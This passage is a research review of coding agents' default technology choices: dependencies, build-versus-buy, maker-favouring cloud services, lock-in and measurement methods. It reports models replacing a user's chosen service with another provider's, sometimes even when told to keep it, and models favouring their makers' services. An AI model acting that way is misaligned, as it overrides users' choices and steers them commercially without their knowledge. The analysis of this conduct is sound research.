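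The agents added imports for at least one library in 29.5% of pull requests, but a new dependency in only 1.3%. They imported 3,988 distinct external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this with the earlier study by Twist, Harman and colleagues, in which each model used only 32 to 39 libraries on 525 benchmark tasks. They suggest that agents use a broader range because they have more autonomy and can see the whole project.

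The two counts can't support that conclusion because they measure different things. The earlier count covers one model at a time, working in Python with no existing project. The later one pools five agents and four languages, and 2,495 of its libraries come from TypeScript and JavaScript. The later count also depends heavily on what the projects already used. For example, if an agent always imports whichever PDF library a project already has, and it works on 1,000 projects that use 50 different PDF libraries between them, the count will be 50 even though the agent never chose a library.

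The study's figures suggest that much of the variety arose this way. Agents imported external libraries in 5,823 pull requests but added dependencies in only 345, so at least 94% of the pull requests with external imports added no dependency. React, the most common library in the TypeScript group, appeared in 1,013 pull requests, most of them presumably in projects already built with it. A fair comparison would count only libraries the agent introduced, over the same number of tasks in the same language.

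The 1.3% may be too low. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, analysed the same collection of pull requests and found 53,277 dependency changes by agents. They classified 45% of these, or about 24,000, as additions, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues included more programming languages but only about a quarter more pull requests, which seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. Twist and Zhang also found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which is surprisingly few for languages whose developers rely on many small packages. If they missed some additions, the 94% is too high.

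The dependencies that agents did add were varied, with 1,119 distinct packages among the 2,128 additions. Twist and Zhang note that much of this variety came from a few pull requests that created new projects. A model's defaults should matter most in those cases, but the study doesn't show whether the users had already named the packages they wanted.

Researchers could separate an agent's choices from those already made in a project by changing the project and keeping the task the same. Singla and colleagues propose this test for a future benchmark, using pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a suitable dependency is already present.

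### A planned experiment on build versus buy

Amplifying's studies measured how often agents write their own code but did not test whether instructions change this. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* is a registered protocol for such a test, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They plan to run Claude Code and Codex on five projects, each in Python and JavaScript: a web server, a file-sharing client, a command-line shell, a data store and a message broker, which passes messages between programs.

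Each project has five stages, and each stage includes at least one job that the agent can do with its own code or an outside library. In one stage of the web server project, for example, the agent has to interpret the first line of an incoming request. It can write code for this or import a library such as h11 for Python. Code that uses features built into the programming language counts as the agent's own.

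The planned comparisons include:

- an instruction file that favours libraries, one that favours custom code, and no instruction file
- the same instructions in a "Skill", a set of instructions that the agent has to find and open itself
- a mild preference for using a library and an explicit ban on writing the function from scratch
- a search tool for finding libraries and their documentation, and no such tool
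- lists of approved or forbidden libraries, and no list

The researchers will also check whether agents tell the user about every library they add. The results should help show whether an agent writes its own code because it prefers to or because it hasn't found a library. For instance, if access to the search tool alone makes an agent use more libraries, it was probably writing its own code partly because it had trouble finding them.

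The main design has one run for each combination of agent, project, stage, language and condition. To check whether this is enough, the researchers will first repeat one project five times without any special instructions. If all five runs make the same build-or-buy choice in at least 80% of combinations, the researchers will keep the single-run design. Otherwise they will use three runs throughout.

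This is a demanding threshold. If an agent builds with probability *p*, the chance that five independent runs all agree is

$$p^5 + (1-p)^5$$

An agent that makes the same decision 95% of the time has only about a 77% chance of making it in all of five runs. In Amplifying's February study, three repeats of a prompt led to the same tool in 73% of cases. Agreement should be higher on whether to build or buy, which is a coarser choice than which tool to use, but the researchers may well need the extra runs.

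In every condition, the agents will start each stage from the same code, written by the researchers, so differences between conditions should reflect the instructions or tools. But the overall share of custom code may depend on the starting code. If it uses few outside libraries, for example, agents might follow that pattern and build more themselves.

The protocol was part of the programme for ESEIW, a software engineering conference held in Munich on October 4–9, 2026. As of early December, the researchers do not appear to have published any results.

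### What does a default in an empty project predict?

A model's default in an empty project predicts little about what it will write when the existing code already contains a clear example. In the controlled experiments, the four agents' defaults were almost perfectly consistent, but the agents departed from them in 359 of 360 trials when all the existing code did the opposite.

Defaults may matter more when the precedents are mixed. When only one of the six files used a lookup table for the priority labels, which was the agents' default, they returned to it in 27 of 60 trials. For the other five pairs, a single file moved them away from their default in only 47 of 299 trials. We would expect this difference if defaults still had some influence, but it could also come from the particular choices in the test, since error handling alone accounts for 27 of the 47.

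Defaults probably matter most when an established project needs something it has never had. Suppose an invoicing app built with Next.js has a database and a login system but no way to take card payments. Knowing which database a model prefers in an empty project is little help in predicting what it will do here, because the app already has one. Its preferred payment service could still be a good guide to what it will add, since no existing code or instruction points to another.

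The best place to measure a model's default is a project with the same language and framework as the planned one. Claude Code handled login differently in Amplifying's Next.js and Python projects, and a test in an empty directory would mix those two defaults because the model might choose either language.

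## Do models favour the services of the companies that built them?

When an agent adds payments, file storage or speech recognition to an app, the company that built it may sell one of the options. Google, Amazon and Alibaba all develop language models and sell cloud services.

Evidence that models favour some companies' services does not show that they favour those of their own makers. For example, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of the speech recognition programs it wrote, although the Chinese company that built it has no stake in Google's products.

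### Which companies did the models of 2024 favour?

The DeepSeek figure comes from *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in January 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. It tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and one each from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash), Meta (Llama 3.1 405B), Alibaba (Qwen-Plus) and DeepSeek (V2.5). The 30 scenarios included payment processing and cloud hosting. For each scenario, the researchers found at least five services from different providers. They then generated 17,014 prompts of six types:

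- writing a new program, with no starting code
- debugging a program
- translating a program from Python to Java
- adding unit tests, which check small parts of a program
- adding a feature
- removing dead code, which has no effect on the result

For the last five types, the prompt included a program that already used a particular service. The models gave 591,083 valid responses, and a script identified the services in them from library names, web addresses and other keywords.

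Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how concentrated each model's choices of provider were in new programs. The index is 0 if a model uses all providers equally and close to 1 if it nearly always uses the same one. The median was 0.80. Speech recognition had the highest average, 0.91, and the seven models together used Google's service in more than 78.7% of the speech recognition programs.

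Convenience may explain part of Google's lead. The prompts for new programs asked for "open-source services", and in one example from the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's code uses Google's speech recognition and translation through Python libraries without an account or a key. Zhang and colleagues describe Google's speech recognition as a paid service, but models may favour a version that needs no sign-up because the code can run immediately.

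The models used Microsoft's Azure much less than its market share would suggest. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the cloud hosting scenario, the models used Amazon in more than 30% of programs and Azure in only 2%. However, all the programs were in Python, and Azure's customers may more often write in other languages, such as Microsoft's C#.

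### Replacing a service that the user had already chosen

The study began when one of the researchers, at work, asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program built on Dragonfly, an open-source speech framework. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's speech recognition instead. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug when given the same request.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues calculated a modification ratio:

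$$MR = \frac{N_m}{N} \times 100\%$$

When prompts included code, the models replaced the service in that code with another provider's in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek and Llama to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models replaced services most often when translating or debugging code, tasks in which they often restructure the whole program. The rate was only 0.3% when they added tests or features.

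The ratio counts every replacement, whoever benefits. Its highest value for any scenario was 12.1%, in data visualisation, where models sometimes swapped a paid service for a simple Python library. In another case, GPT-4o replaced Google's image service with an open-source library. Google gained more replacements than any other company, but its share was only 14.9%.

Some of the cases may not be replacements. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks GPT-3.5 Turbo to add live translation to a customer service bot that uses Azure for speech. The reply contains only the new translation code, which uses Google, and that code may have been an addition to the existing program.

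People often miss these changes. Zhang and colleagues showed 50 people with research or development experience responses in which a model had replaced a service, and 87% of their votes were to accept the response. When the researchers pointed out the change in the Dragonfly case, 60% said it undermined the user's right to choose.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent replacements by adding instructions to the prompt. They tested these on 200 prompts with code, aiming for half that had triggered replacements before, so the starting rate was much higher than 2%. The averages for the seven models were:

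| Added instruction | Responses with a replaced service |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Think step by step | 26.8% |
| Do not change the service | 19.9% |
| Use this named service | 10.0% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 43.6% |

Even when told which service to keep, the models replaced it in one response in ten. The request for fairness seems to have backfired, and the paper does not explain why. Asking for five versions that used different providers was the only instruction that clearly reduced concentration for new programs. It lowered the average Gini index from 0.86 to 0.76 on a set of 20 prompts, but the user then has to choose between five programs.

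### Did Google's model favour Google?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer a service in 15 of the scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google's in eight of them and used Google 2.43 times as often as Amazon overall, the highest ratio of any model. Of its replacements, 22.5% went to Google, also the highest share of any model.

Most of the other models favoured Amazon, which suggests that Gemini did favour Google, its maker. But Llama 3.1, from Meta, also used Google much more than Amazon. OpenAI's models did not similarly favour Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, which accounted for less than 8% of each model's use in these scenarios.

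To test whether a model favours its maker, researchers need to know how often other companies' models choose the same service. Suppose a cloud company's model uses the company's file storage in 60% of programs. If other companies' models use that storage in 58%, the service is probably just popular or well documented. If they use it in 20%, the gap of 40 percentage points needs explaining.

### A benchmark with a control group

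Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, built a benchmark called VIBench to test whether models favour their providers' services. "VIB" stands for "vertical integration bias", after the economists' term for one company owning several stages of production. The benchmark has 20 Python scenarios, such as storing files or passing messages between programs. For each scenario, comparable services are available from at least four of five groups: Amazon, Google, Alibaba, IBM, and Microsoft and OpenAI counted together.

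Catal and colleagues tested ten models from these groups and used DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast as controls, because their makers have no known tie to any of the five. They tested no Anthropic models.

A script identified the providers in each piece of code. If the code used two providers, each counted as half. The score for a model is

$$\text{VIB} = \sum_s w_s \,(p_s - c_s)$$

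where *p*ₛ is the share of the model's code in scenario *s* that uses its maker's services, *c*ₛ is the average share for the three controls using those same services, and *w*ₛ is the scenario's share of the model's outputs. A positive score means that the model uses its maker's services more than the controls do.

The 13 models first gave 15,600 responses to single requests for a piece of code. Ten of them then worked as agents in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and built ten-file projects in 2,000 runs. Four files in each project covered the same tasks as the single requests, so the two settings are comparable. The table shows the controls' average in brackets and the differences in percentage points.

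| Model | Maker's services, single response | Difference | Maker's services, agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% (28.2%) | +18.8 | 71.4% (32.2%) | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% (28.2%) | −4.5 | 48.5% (32.2%) | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% (27.2%) | +0.5 | 26.8% (19.9%) | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.1% (27.2%) | +7.9 | 38.1% (19.9%) | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 37.9% (25.7%) | +12.2 | 53.1% (22.3%) | +30.8 |
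| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | 11.8% (25.7%) | −13.8 | Not tested | |
| Granite 4.0 Small (IBM) | 3.2% (0.2%) | +2.9 | 4.0% (1.6%) | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny (IBM) | 2.8% (0.2%) | +2.6 | Not tested | |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.2% (0.3%) | 0.0 | 4.4% (1.2%) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | 3.3% (0.3%) | +3.1 | Not tested | |

In single responses, six of the ten models used their maker's services significantly more than the controls did, and two used them significantly less. One of Amazon's two models used Amazon's services more than the controls did and the other used them less. Google's two models were split in the same way, so a model's maker alone is not enough to predict whether it will favour that company's services.

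All seven models favoured their makers' services when working as agents, but a wider gap between a model and the controls doesn't always mean that the model used those services more. GPT-5.4 used Microsoft and OpenAI services slightly less as an agent than in single responses, and its gap grew because the controls used them much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash did use Google services more, in 71% of its code as an agent compared with 47% in single responses.

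The result can also depend on which controls the researchers pick, because the controls use the same company's services at different rates. In single responses, Mistral used Google services in 33.7% of its code, while Grok used them in 18.9%. Catal and colleagues recalculated every score with each possible subset of the three controls. In single responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least +13.3 with every subset, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score ranged from −10.0 to +4.8.

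A model can concentrate its choices on a few services without favouring its maker. Across the ten models, there was almost no correlation (−0.015) between the Gini index and the VIBench score in single responses. Qwen 3.6 Plus had the highest Gini index of the ten, 0.82, but did not favour its maker, Alibaba, at all.

### When the prompt doesn't list the options

Some of VIBench's prompts list the available providers, and others ask the model to fill gaps in existing code. Its plain requests, which describe the job without naming a provider, are the closest to a project setup task. When models answered plain requests in a single response, only Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly favoured its maker's services, by 30.9 points. In agentic work, four of seven models did: Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.1 points, GPT-5.4 Mini by 22.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 39.3 and Nova Pro by 51.0.

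The IBM and Alibaba models favoured their makers' services mainly when the prompt listed those services, and hardly did so by default. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash, for example, scored 0.0 on plain requests and +9.2 with a list.

The order in which services are listed also matters. In a separate test with four of the models, agents used their maker's service in 67.3% of cases when it was listed first and 30.2% when it was listed last. Catal and colleagues varied the order in the main experiment so that list position would not favour any one company.

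Even the plain requests tell the model to use an outside service, so an agent can't write its own code instead, which Claude Code often chose to do in Amplifying's studies. The scores measure which company's service a model chooses when it has to use an outside service.

Catal and colleagues also tested whether the agents favoured their makers more because they were planning ten files at once. They asked three models to write the whole project in a single response, without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used Google's services in 43% of the code, compared with 79% as an agent, and Nova Pro used Amazon's in 23%, compared with 70%. GPT-5.4 Mini changed much less, from 38% to 44%. Working in steps seems to strengthen the tendency in the first two models, but the experiment doesn't show why.

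The cause of the favouritism is also unknown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini, deliberately or not, on good examples of code for its own services. Catal and colleagues measured only the code and say their results are not evidence of intent.

### Does the first choice carry over to later files?

Using a company's service for one job may lead an agent to use that company for others. When a project depends so heavily on one provider that leaving becomes difficult, developers call this lock-in.

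Four of the ten files in each VIBench project do jobs that don't depend on the main one. In the messaging project, for example, they summarise results, check text for unsafe content, translate messages and store records. An agent that sends messages through Google could use any company's services for these jobs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in 75.6% of runs, and in those runs Google made up 90.3% of its choices in the four independent files. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 40.9% and 79.3%.

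This could be partly because using one provider means fewer accounts and keys to manage. Catal and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which all three controls had also picked the same company for the first file. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with Google for 91.7% of later choices, compared with 45.2% for the controls. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 and Nova Pro each stayed with their maker at least 30 percentage points more often than the controls did. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed with Google about as often as the controls, at 48.9% compared with 46.5%.

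In a further experiment, Catal and colleagues made the first choice themselves, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro a finished first file that used services from Google, from Amazon, or from Microsoft and OpenAI. The models continued with the same company in 78.2% of later choices when it was their maker and in 50.3% when it was a competitor. They tended to follow the existing code in both cases, as the agents in *Precedent or Intent?* did.

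### Is it the model or the product?

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can build apps. In October 2026, Amplifying gave Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, the same app request. Dots published through OpenAI's own platform, ChatGPT Sites, which runs on Cloudflare's infrastructure. Muse built servers, databases and sign-in with four different stacks. It then tried to make the apps public through tunnels, which connect a program on a private machine to the internet, but did not finish publishing them.

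Amplifying describes OpenAI's platform as the default for Dots, but the product's design could produce this apparent favouritism whatever the model prefers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT sites* lists hosting, access controls, storage and database support among the features of Sites. According to OpenAI's help page, a user starts Sites by asking ChatGPT to build a website. An agent with such a tool can publish an app straight away, while another host might require the user to open an account first.

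The product may also determine part of the stack. *vinext-starter*, a GitHub template for Sites projects, includes a framework and optional support for Cloudflare's D1 database and the Drizzle library. If Dots start from a template like this, their use of D1 is weak evidence of what the model would have chosen in an empty directory.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the model and the product one at a time. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots run on GPT-6 Astra and that each has its own cloud computer. Researchers could run the same model in an independent harness where several hosting services are equally ready to use. If it still published with OpenAI, the model itself would have a preference. OpenAI could also put another company's model inside Dots. If that model also published through Sites, the product's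 design would be enough to explain the result.

VIBench tested models in OpenCode, a harness that none of the models' developers makes, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's use of Google services there can't be a default that Google built into the harness. The size of the preference still depended on the harness. On plain requests, Nova Pro favoured Amazon by 51.0 points in OpenCode but by 26.2 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

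Comparisons between commercial agents usually change both the model and the harness, which is the software around the model. Either could explain why Codex picked OpenAI's Statsig and Claude Code picked Anthropic's Bun.

### Would a pass rate have revealed the favouritism?

Zhang and colleagues did not run the code, partly because many of the services require a paid account, so they report no pass rate. Catal and colleagues report neither a pass rate nor any tests of whether the code in their study worked.

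Tests would probably not have exposed the pattern, because a test that only checks whether a message arrives would accept both Nova Pro's Amazon version and Gemini's Google version. If the test environment simulated only Amazon's services, Gemini would lose points for choosing Google, but the lower score would look like a lack of skill.

Replacing a user's existing service is easier to catch, because a test written for the original Azure connection would fail if the model had switched to Google. But the pass rate would combine this failure with all the others, so someone would have to read the code to learn that the model had changed providers and which company benefited.

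A model's position in a coding ranking doesn't seem to predict how strongly it prefers particular providers. Zhang and colleagues ranked six of their seven models by coding ability and compared the ranking with two measures of provider preference. The rank correlation was −0.09 for the Gini index and 0.49 for the number of replacements. Neither is significant, but with only six models a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be so, and the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

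VIBench includes a flagship model and a cheaper one from each company where possible. In single responses, the cheaper models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba favoured their makers more than the flagships did. The opposite was true of Amazon's models, and there was almost no difference between IBM's two.

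## When is a default choice a bias, and does it change software at large?

VIBench had control models to compare against, but most technology choices have no control group. A model that builds nearly every web server with Flask has a preference. To call that preference a bias, a researcher has to say what the model should have done instead.

The table applies six possible standards to one earlier result, that eight older models used Flask in 88% of their Python web servers and FastAPI in 9%.

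| Standard | How it applies | Verdict on Flask |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | The request has none | None |
| Stated requirements | Both frameworks can run a backend web server | No bias |
| Expert judgement | Nobody asked a panel of experts | Unknown |
| Market share | 38% of surveyed Python developers used FastAPI in 2024 | Overused |
| Growth in popularity | FastAPI was gaining GitHub stars much faster | Overused |
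| User's instructions | The user named no framework | No bias |

The market-share figure comes from a survey of more than 30,000 people by the Python Software Foundation and JetBrains. JetBrains' *The Most Popular Python Frameworks and Libraries in 2025* (2025) lists FastAPI first, up nine percentage points from 2023. It isn't obvious how often a model should use FastAPI to meet this standard. A model that matched the market would use it in roughly 38% of web servers, while one that followed the market leader would use it every time. The survey also took place in October and November 2024, after the models' training data ended.

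The verdicts also differ for NumPy. Up to 45% of a model's NumPy use departed from the reference solutions, which suggests a bias. But NumPy is one of Python's most widely used libraries, so heavy use fits the market. The prompt also told the models to import an external library, which was, if anything, a reason to use NumPy.

### Which standards hold up?

Twist and colleagues measured growth in popularity by GitHub stars, which they acknowledge are an imperfect measure. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) found that a project's stars correlate only weakly with its number of commits, or recorded changes, and that fast growth in stars came mainly from active promotion. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes people faking stars to promote a product, improve a résumé or spread malware. Nothing suggests that FastAPI's growth was artificial, but stars measure attention more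 than quality.

Twist and colleagues also concluded from four comparisons that models prefer established libraries to newer ones with more momentum. Two of the comparisons fit that conclusion well. FastAPI is eight years younger than Flask, and Polars, which the models never used, is ten years younger than pandas, which they used for 58% of tasks. The other two fit less well. Plotly is only two years younger than Matplotlib. For distributed computing, the models preferred Dask, from 2015, to Celery, which dates from 2009 and has more stars, so neither age nor stars can explain that choice.

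The claim that Python was a poor choice for the five demanding projects rests on the researchers' own expert judgement. They relied on published comparisons of languages and did not measure the programs that the models wrote. They are probably right about a finished trading platform, but less clearly right about the initial code that the prompts requested, which could be a prototype.

A numerical requirement would remove much of the need for expert judgement. "Low latency" has no fixed meaning, but if the request had asked for a response within 50 microseconds, anyone could test whether the Python version met it.

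Reference solutions are a weak standard because each task has only one. If five programmers had solved each task, some of the apparently unnecessary NumPy use would probably have turned out to be ordinary.

The user's instructions are the clearest standard. If the user has asked to keep Azure, a model is wrong to replace it with Google's service, even if Google's is good. But this standard can rarely show that a default is biased, because defaults apply when the user hasn't named a technology. Stated requirements are the next best standard, although they often leave several acceptable options.

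### Are conventional defaults good ones?

Suppose an agent builds the invoicing app with Next.js, PostgreSQL and Stripe, which most web developers would recognise. When something breaks, the owner can find documentation, other people's answers to the same problem and someone to hire. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that models tend to choose widely adopted libraries that need little maintenance and have licences that put few conditions on reuse, but some of the libraries didn't work without extra setup.

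*Choose Boring Technology, Revisited* (2025) argues that AI coding tools make advice from the engineer Dan McKinley more important. McKinley wrote that a company has a limited number of "innovation tokens" and uses one on each unfamiliar technology, so it should rely on well-understood tools unless it has a strong reason not to.

Models may also write more reliable code with familiar tools. Across more than 135,000 code-generation requests, *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* found that models succeeded more often with mainstream languages and frameworks. The gap may have narrowed since that study, which tested models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the newer models that Wu and colleagues tested solved nearly as many contest problems in OCaml as in Python.

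A conventional default does harm when it doesn't suit the job and the user doesn't know enough to notice. Such defaults can also make many applications depend on a few suppliers, so that one outage, price rise or security flaw affects all of them. And if models rarely choose a new tool, fewer people use it, which leaves less public code for later models to learn from. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* warns of this feedback loop but does not treat models as the only influence on what developers adopt.

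In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, the software developer Willison (2026) doubts that newer tools are still at such a disadvantage. He got excellent results with brand-new tools by telling the agent to read their help pages first. This is good evidence that current agents can use tools missing from their training data, but weaker evidence about which tools they choose by default, because Willison named the tools in the prompt.

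*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that many open-source projects earn their returns from direct contact with users, and that AI tools appear to replace some of that contact. A library that models favour could then appear in more applications while its maintainers hear from fewer of its users.

### When is it better to write the code?

An agent can write a function itself instead of choosing a library, as Claude Code did for a third of its picks in Amplifying's March study. Whether this is a bias against libraries depends on the drawbacks and benefits of custom code. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, measured both for 44 Python modules they developed with language models. Each module is a single file that uses only Python's standard library, and most replace a popular outside library.

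For each module, the developer wrote a specification of what it should do, and a model then wrote the code. In a separate session, a model wrote tests from the specification without seeing that code. Ding and Stevens also gave the module and the original library the same inputs and checked that their outputs matched. All 44 modules passed, though some deliberately leave out features of the original.

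To compare speed, they divided the original library's running time by the module's:

$$r = \frac{t_{\text{library}}}{t_{\text{module}}}$$

A value of 2 means that the module is twice as fast. Ding and Stevens treated anything from 0.5 to 2 as equivalent.

| Speed of the module | Number of modules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than twice as fast | 19 | Reading YAML, a format for settings files: 6–7 times faster |
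| Equivalent | 11 | Reading settings from a .env file |
| Less than half as fast | 6 | Processing PNG images: 7–45 times slower |
| Depends on the operation | 8 | Protocols for communication between agents |

The faster modules do less than general-purpose libraries, since a narrow replacement can omit the layers for plug-ins and configuration. The slower modules replace libraries whose critical parts are written in compiled languages such as C, while Python has to process each byte or pixel in an ordinary loop. The encryption module was 300 to 17,000 times slower than the original when written purely in Python. When it passed the work to OpenSSL, an encryption program already installed on the computer, it was 1.5 to 8 times faster than the original.

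The modules are also small, with a median size of 31 KB compared with 700 KB for the original libraries and everything they install. Replacing 39 libraries removed 88 packages maintained by 128 accounts on PyPI, Python's main package registry. An attacker who took over any of those accounts could have put malicious code into the applications that used its packages. Using only the standard library also prevents a model from importing a package that doesn't exist, a mistake attackers can exploit by registering the invented name.

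These figures don't show that the replacements are more secure. The library versions that Ding and Stevens tested had no known vulnerabilities. The replacements also score zero because they contain no outside code, and the paper reports no security audit of them. When someone finds a flaw in a popular library, its maintainers can fix it for everyone, whereas with copied or custom code, each application's owner has to install the fix or write it.

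More complex modules also took much more work. A simple module typically took about ten minutes and one to three attempts by the model. The largest modules took more than an hour and always needed a person to design the structure.

Compatibility depended heavily on the specification. Ding and Stevens ran model-written versions against human-written tests that the model had not seen. The YAML reader passed all 67 tests, but a module for retrying failed operations passed only 7 of 36. The retry module's specification had left names and other details open, and the model had chosen different ones from those the tests required.

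Ding and Stevens recommend replacing a library when the job is narrow, the result is easy to check against the original, and size or outside dependencies matter. They would keep libraries that rely on compiled code or offer many features. By this advice, an agent could reasonably write its own code to read the invoicing app's settings, but should import a library to process customers' logos.

The advice doesn't justify custom code in general. Ding and Stevens chose libraries that seemed replaceable and excluded heavy numerical ones such as NumPy. They also had the original library to test against and a person to review the result. An agent that writes its own login system because it can't open an account with a login service may have neither.

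### Do agents' defaults show up in public code?

Agents now produce enough software for their defaults to matter. Vercel, the hosting company, says coding agents started more than 50% of deployments on its platform as of September 2026. In a June press release, it said the share had been under 3% six months earlier. These figures are Vercel's own, published to promote its services for agents, and cover only its platform.

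A share of deployments also differs from a share of projects, because each update to an application can count as a new deployment. Notable Capital's *Meet your new customer*, an investment firm's newsletter, reports that teams using Claude deploy 7.5 times more often. If agent-run projects deployed that much more often than others, agents could start half of all deployments while running only about 12% of the projects. The share of deployments doesn't show that the agents chose Vercel, either. Vercel (2026) claims that when developers ask their harness where to deploy, "you get Vercel", but an agent updating an existing site normally uses the site's existing host.

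Public repositories provide more independent evidence. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, examined 12,794 GitHub projects created after late August 2025. They found traces of agents, such as instruction files and commits signed by an agent, in 72% of the projects, compared with 26% of the older projects in their previous study, *Agentic Much?* (2026).

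They then compared the programming languages of the newer and older projects that had agent files:

| Language | Newer projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 30.7% | 21.4% |
| Python | 20.3% | 14.1% |
| Rust | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Go | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| C# | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| C++ | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Java | 0.7% | 3.1% |

Rust was the most over-represented programming language in the newer projects, with about twice its share in the older ones. Part of the increase may come from counting some projects under several languages. The shares of the listed languages add up to about 150% for the newer projects but only 110% for the older ones. As a share of all listings, Rust rose by about half, from 4.8% to 7.0%.

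Twist and colleagues found that no model wrote any of their five projects in Rust, but they tested models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models used Rust for a quarter of their ProgramBench solutions, so the finding need not conflict with the increase.

The GitHub data can't show whether a person or an agent chose the language. If a developer typed "write this in Rust", the repository would look the same as if the agent had picked Rust. A few people could also noticeably affect the totals, since one developer created more repositories with agent traces during the study period than Microsoft did.

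The data also cannot show that agents caused the shift. Both groups of projects used agents, so comparing newer projects with older ones reveals little about what would have happened without agents. New projects might have moved towards Rust anyway. The groups also differ in subject, with AI agents and tools for them far more common among the newer projects. A comparison with projects that show no traces of agents would be unreliable too, because many of those projects probably used agents without leaving traces. In the newer projects, the median commit classified as human added 29 lines, compared with 10 in the older ones, and Robbes and colleagues suspect that agents wrote much of this extra code.

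Some people may choose a language because they expect an agent to write the code. Robbes and colleagues note that Rust's extensive checks before a program runs give agents detailed feedback on their mistakes. GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* makes a similar argument about languages such as TypeScript, which require or encourage programmers to declare what kind of data each variable holds. TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub in August 2025, and GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* attributes this partly to AI. GitHub has an interest in that explanation because it sells an AI coding assistant. If that explanation is right, AI can change which languages people use even when the model's default plays no part.

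### Has code become more alike?

If models share the same habits, the code they write might become more uniform. Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, looked for this in 50 long-lived open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python. They took copies of each project from 2021 (before ChatGPT), 2024 and 2026, by which time all the projects showed traces of AI agents.

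They paired each function with similar ones from the same project and scored how alike each pair was in meaning and in form. They scored meaning with two language models that represent each function as a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that do similar jobs. They scored form by comparing the words and structure of the code. The 2024 and 2026 scores cover only functions added since the previous copy.

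Similarity did not rise consistently. In Java, similarity of form was lower in both 2024 and 2026 than in 2021, by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of the two measures of similarity in meaning also fell. Python showed no statistically significant change, although a rise in similarity of form between 2024 and 2026 was close to significant (adjusted p = 0.063).

The method may partly explain the fall in Java. The 2021 copies contained about a million functions in total, while the later groups had about 100,000 and 90,000 new ones. A function is more likely to have a close match in a larger pool, so the 2021 scores could be higher for that reason alone. Marchezan and colleagues also had no comparison group of projects that did not use agents.

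Even a perfect measure of code similarity would not show whether projects were converging on the same technologies. Two invoicing apps could both use Next.js, Supabase and Stripe but have very different functions because one handles subscriptions and the other construction contracts. Apps with different databases could also have almost identical functions for adding up an invoice.

The study also compares functions only within each project, so the scores could stay the same even if every new application switched to the same framework. All 50 projects began before 2020, so their developers chose the main language, and probably the framework, long before an agent could. To detect convergence in technology choices, researchers would need to compare the packages required by new projects from year to year and find out which of those packages users had asked for.

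## How should a model's technology preferences be measured?

A model's preference for a technology is how often it chooses that technology when a request leaves the choice open. To measure it, researchers can give the model many such requests and count what it uses. The result depends heavily on which requests they give and what they count as using a technology.

### Writing the requests

The test should use many requests that resemble what people ask for. Twist and colleagues used five project descriptions for libraries and five for languages, which is too few to say much about new projects in general. For their study of service providers, Zhang and colleagues collected application examples from the open-source community and sorted them into 30 scenarios with 145 specific requirements.

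A description should neither name a technology nor hint at one. In the protocol *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, one researcher drafts each description, and other researchers flag any wording that names a library or framework, or that leans towards building or buying. They revise and review until two rounds in a row produce no flags. Zhang and colleagues' prompts might have failed such a review because they asked for "open-source services", which could have steered models away from paid ones.

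The protocol also drops a description if a script can't classify both agents' trial output as build or buy. This keeps ambiguous cases out of the planned experiment, but a general survey of preferences should include them, because an agent that mixes its own code with a library has still made a choice.

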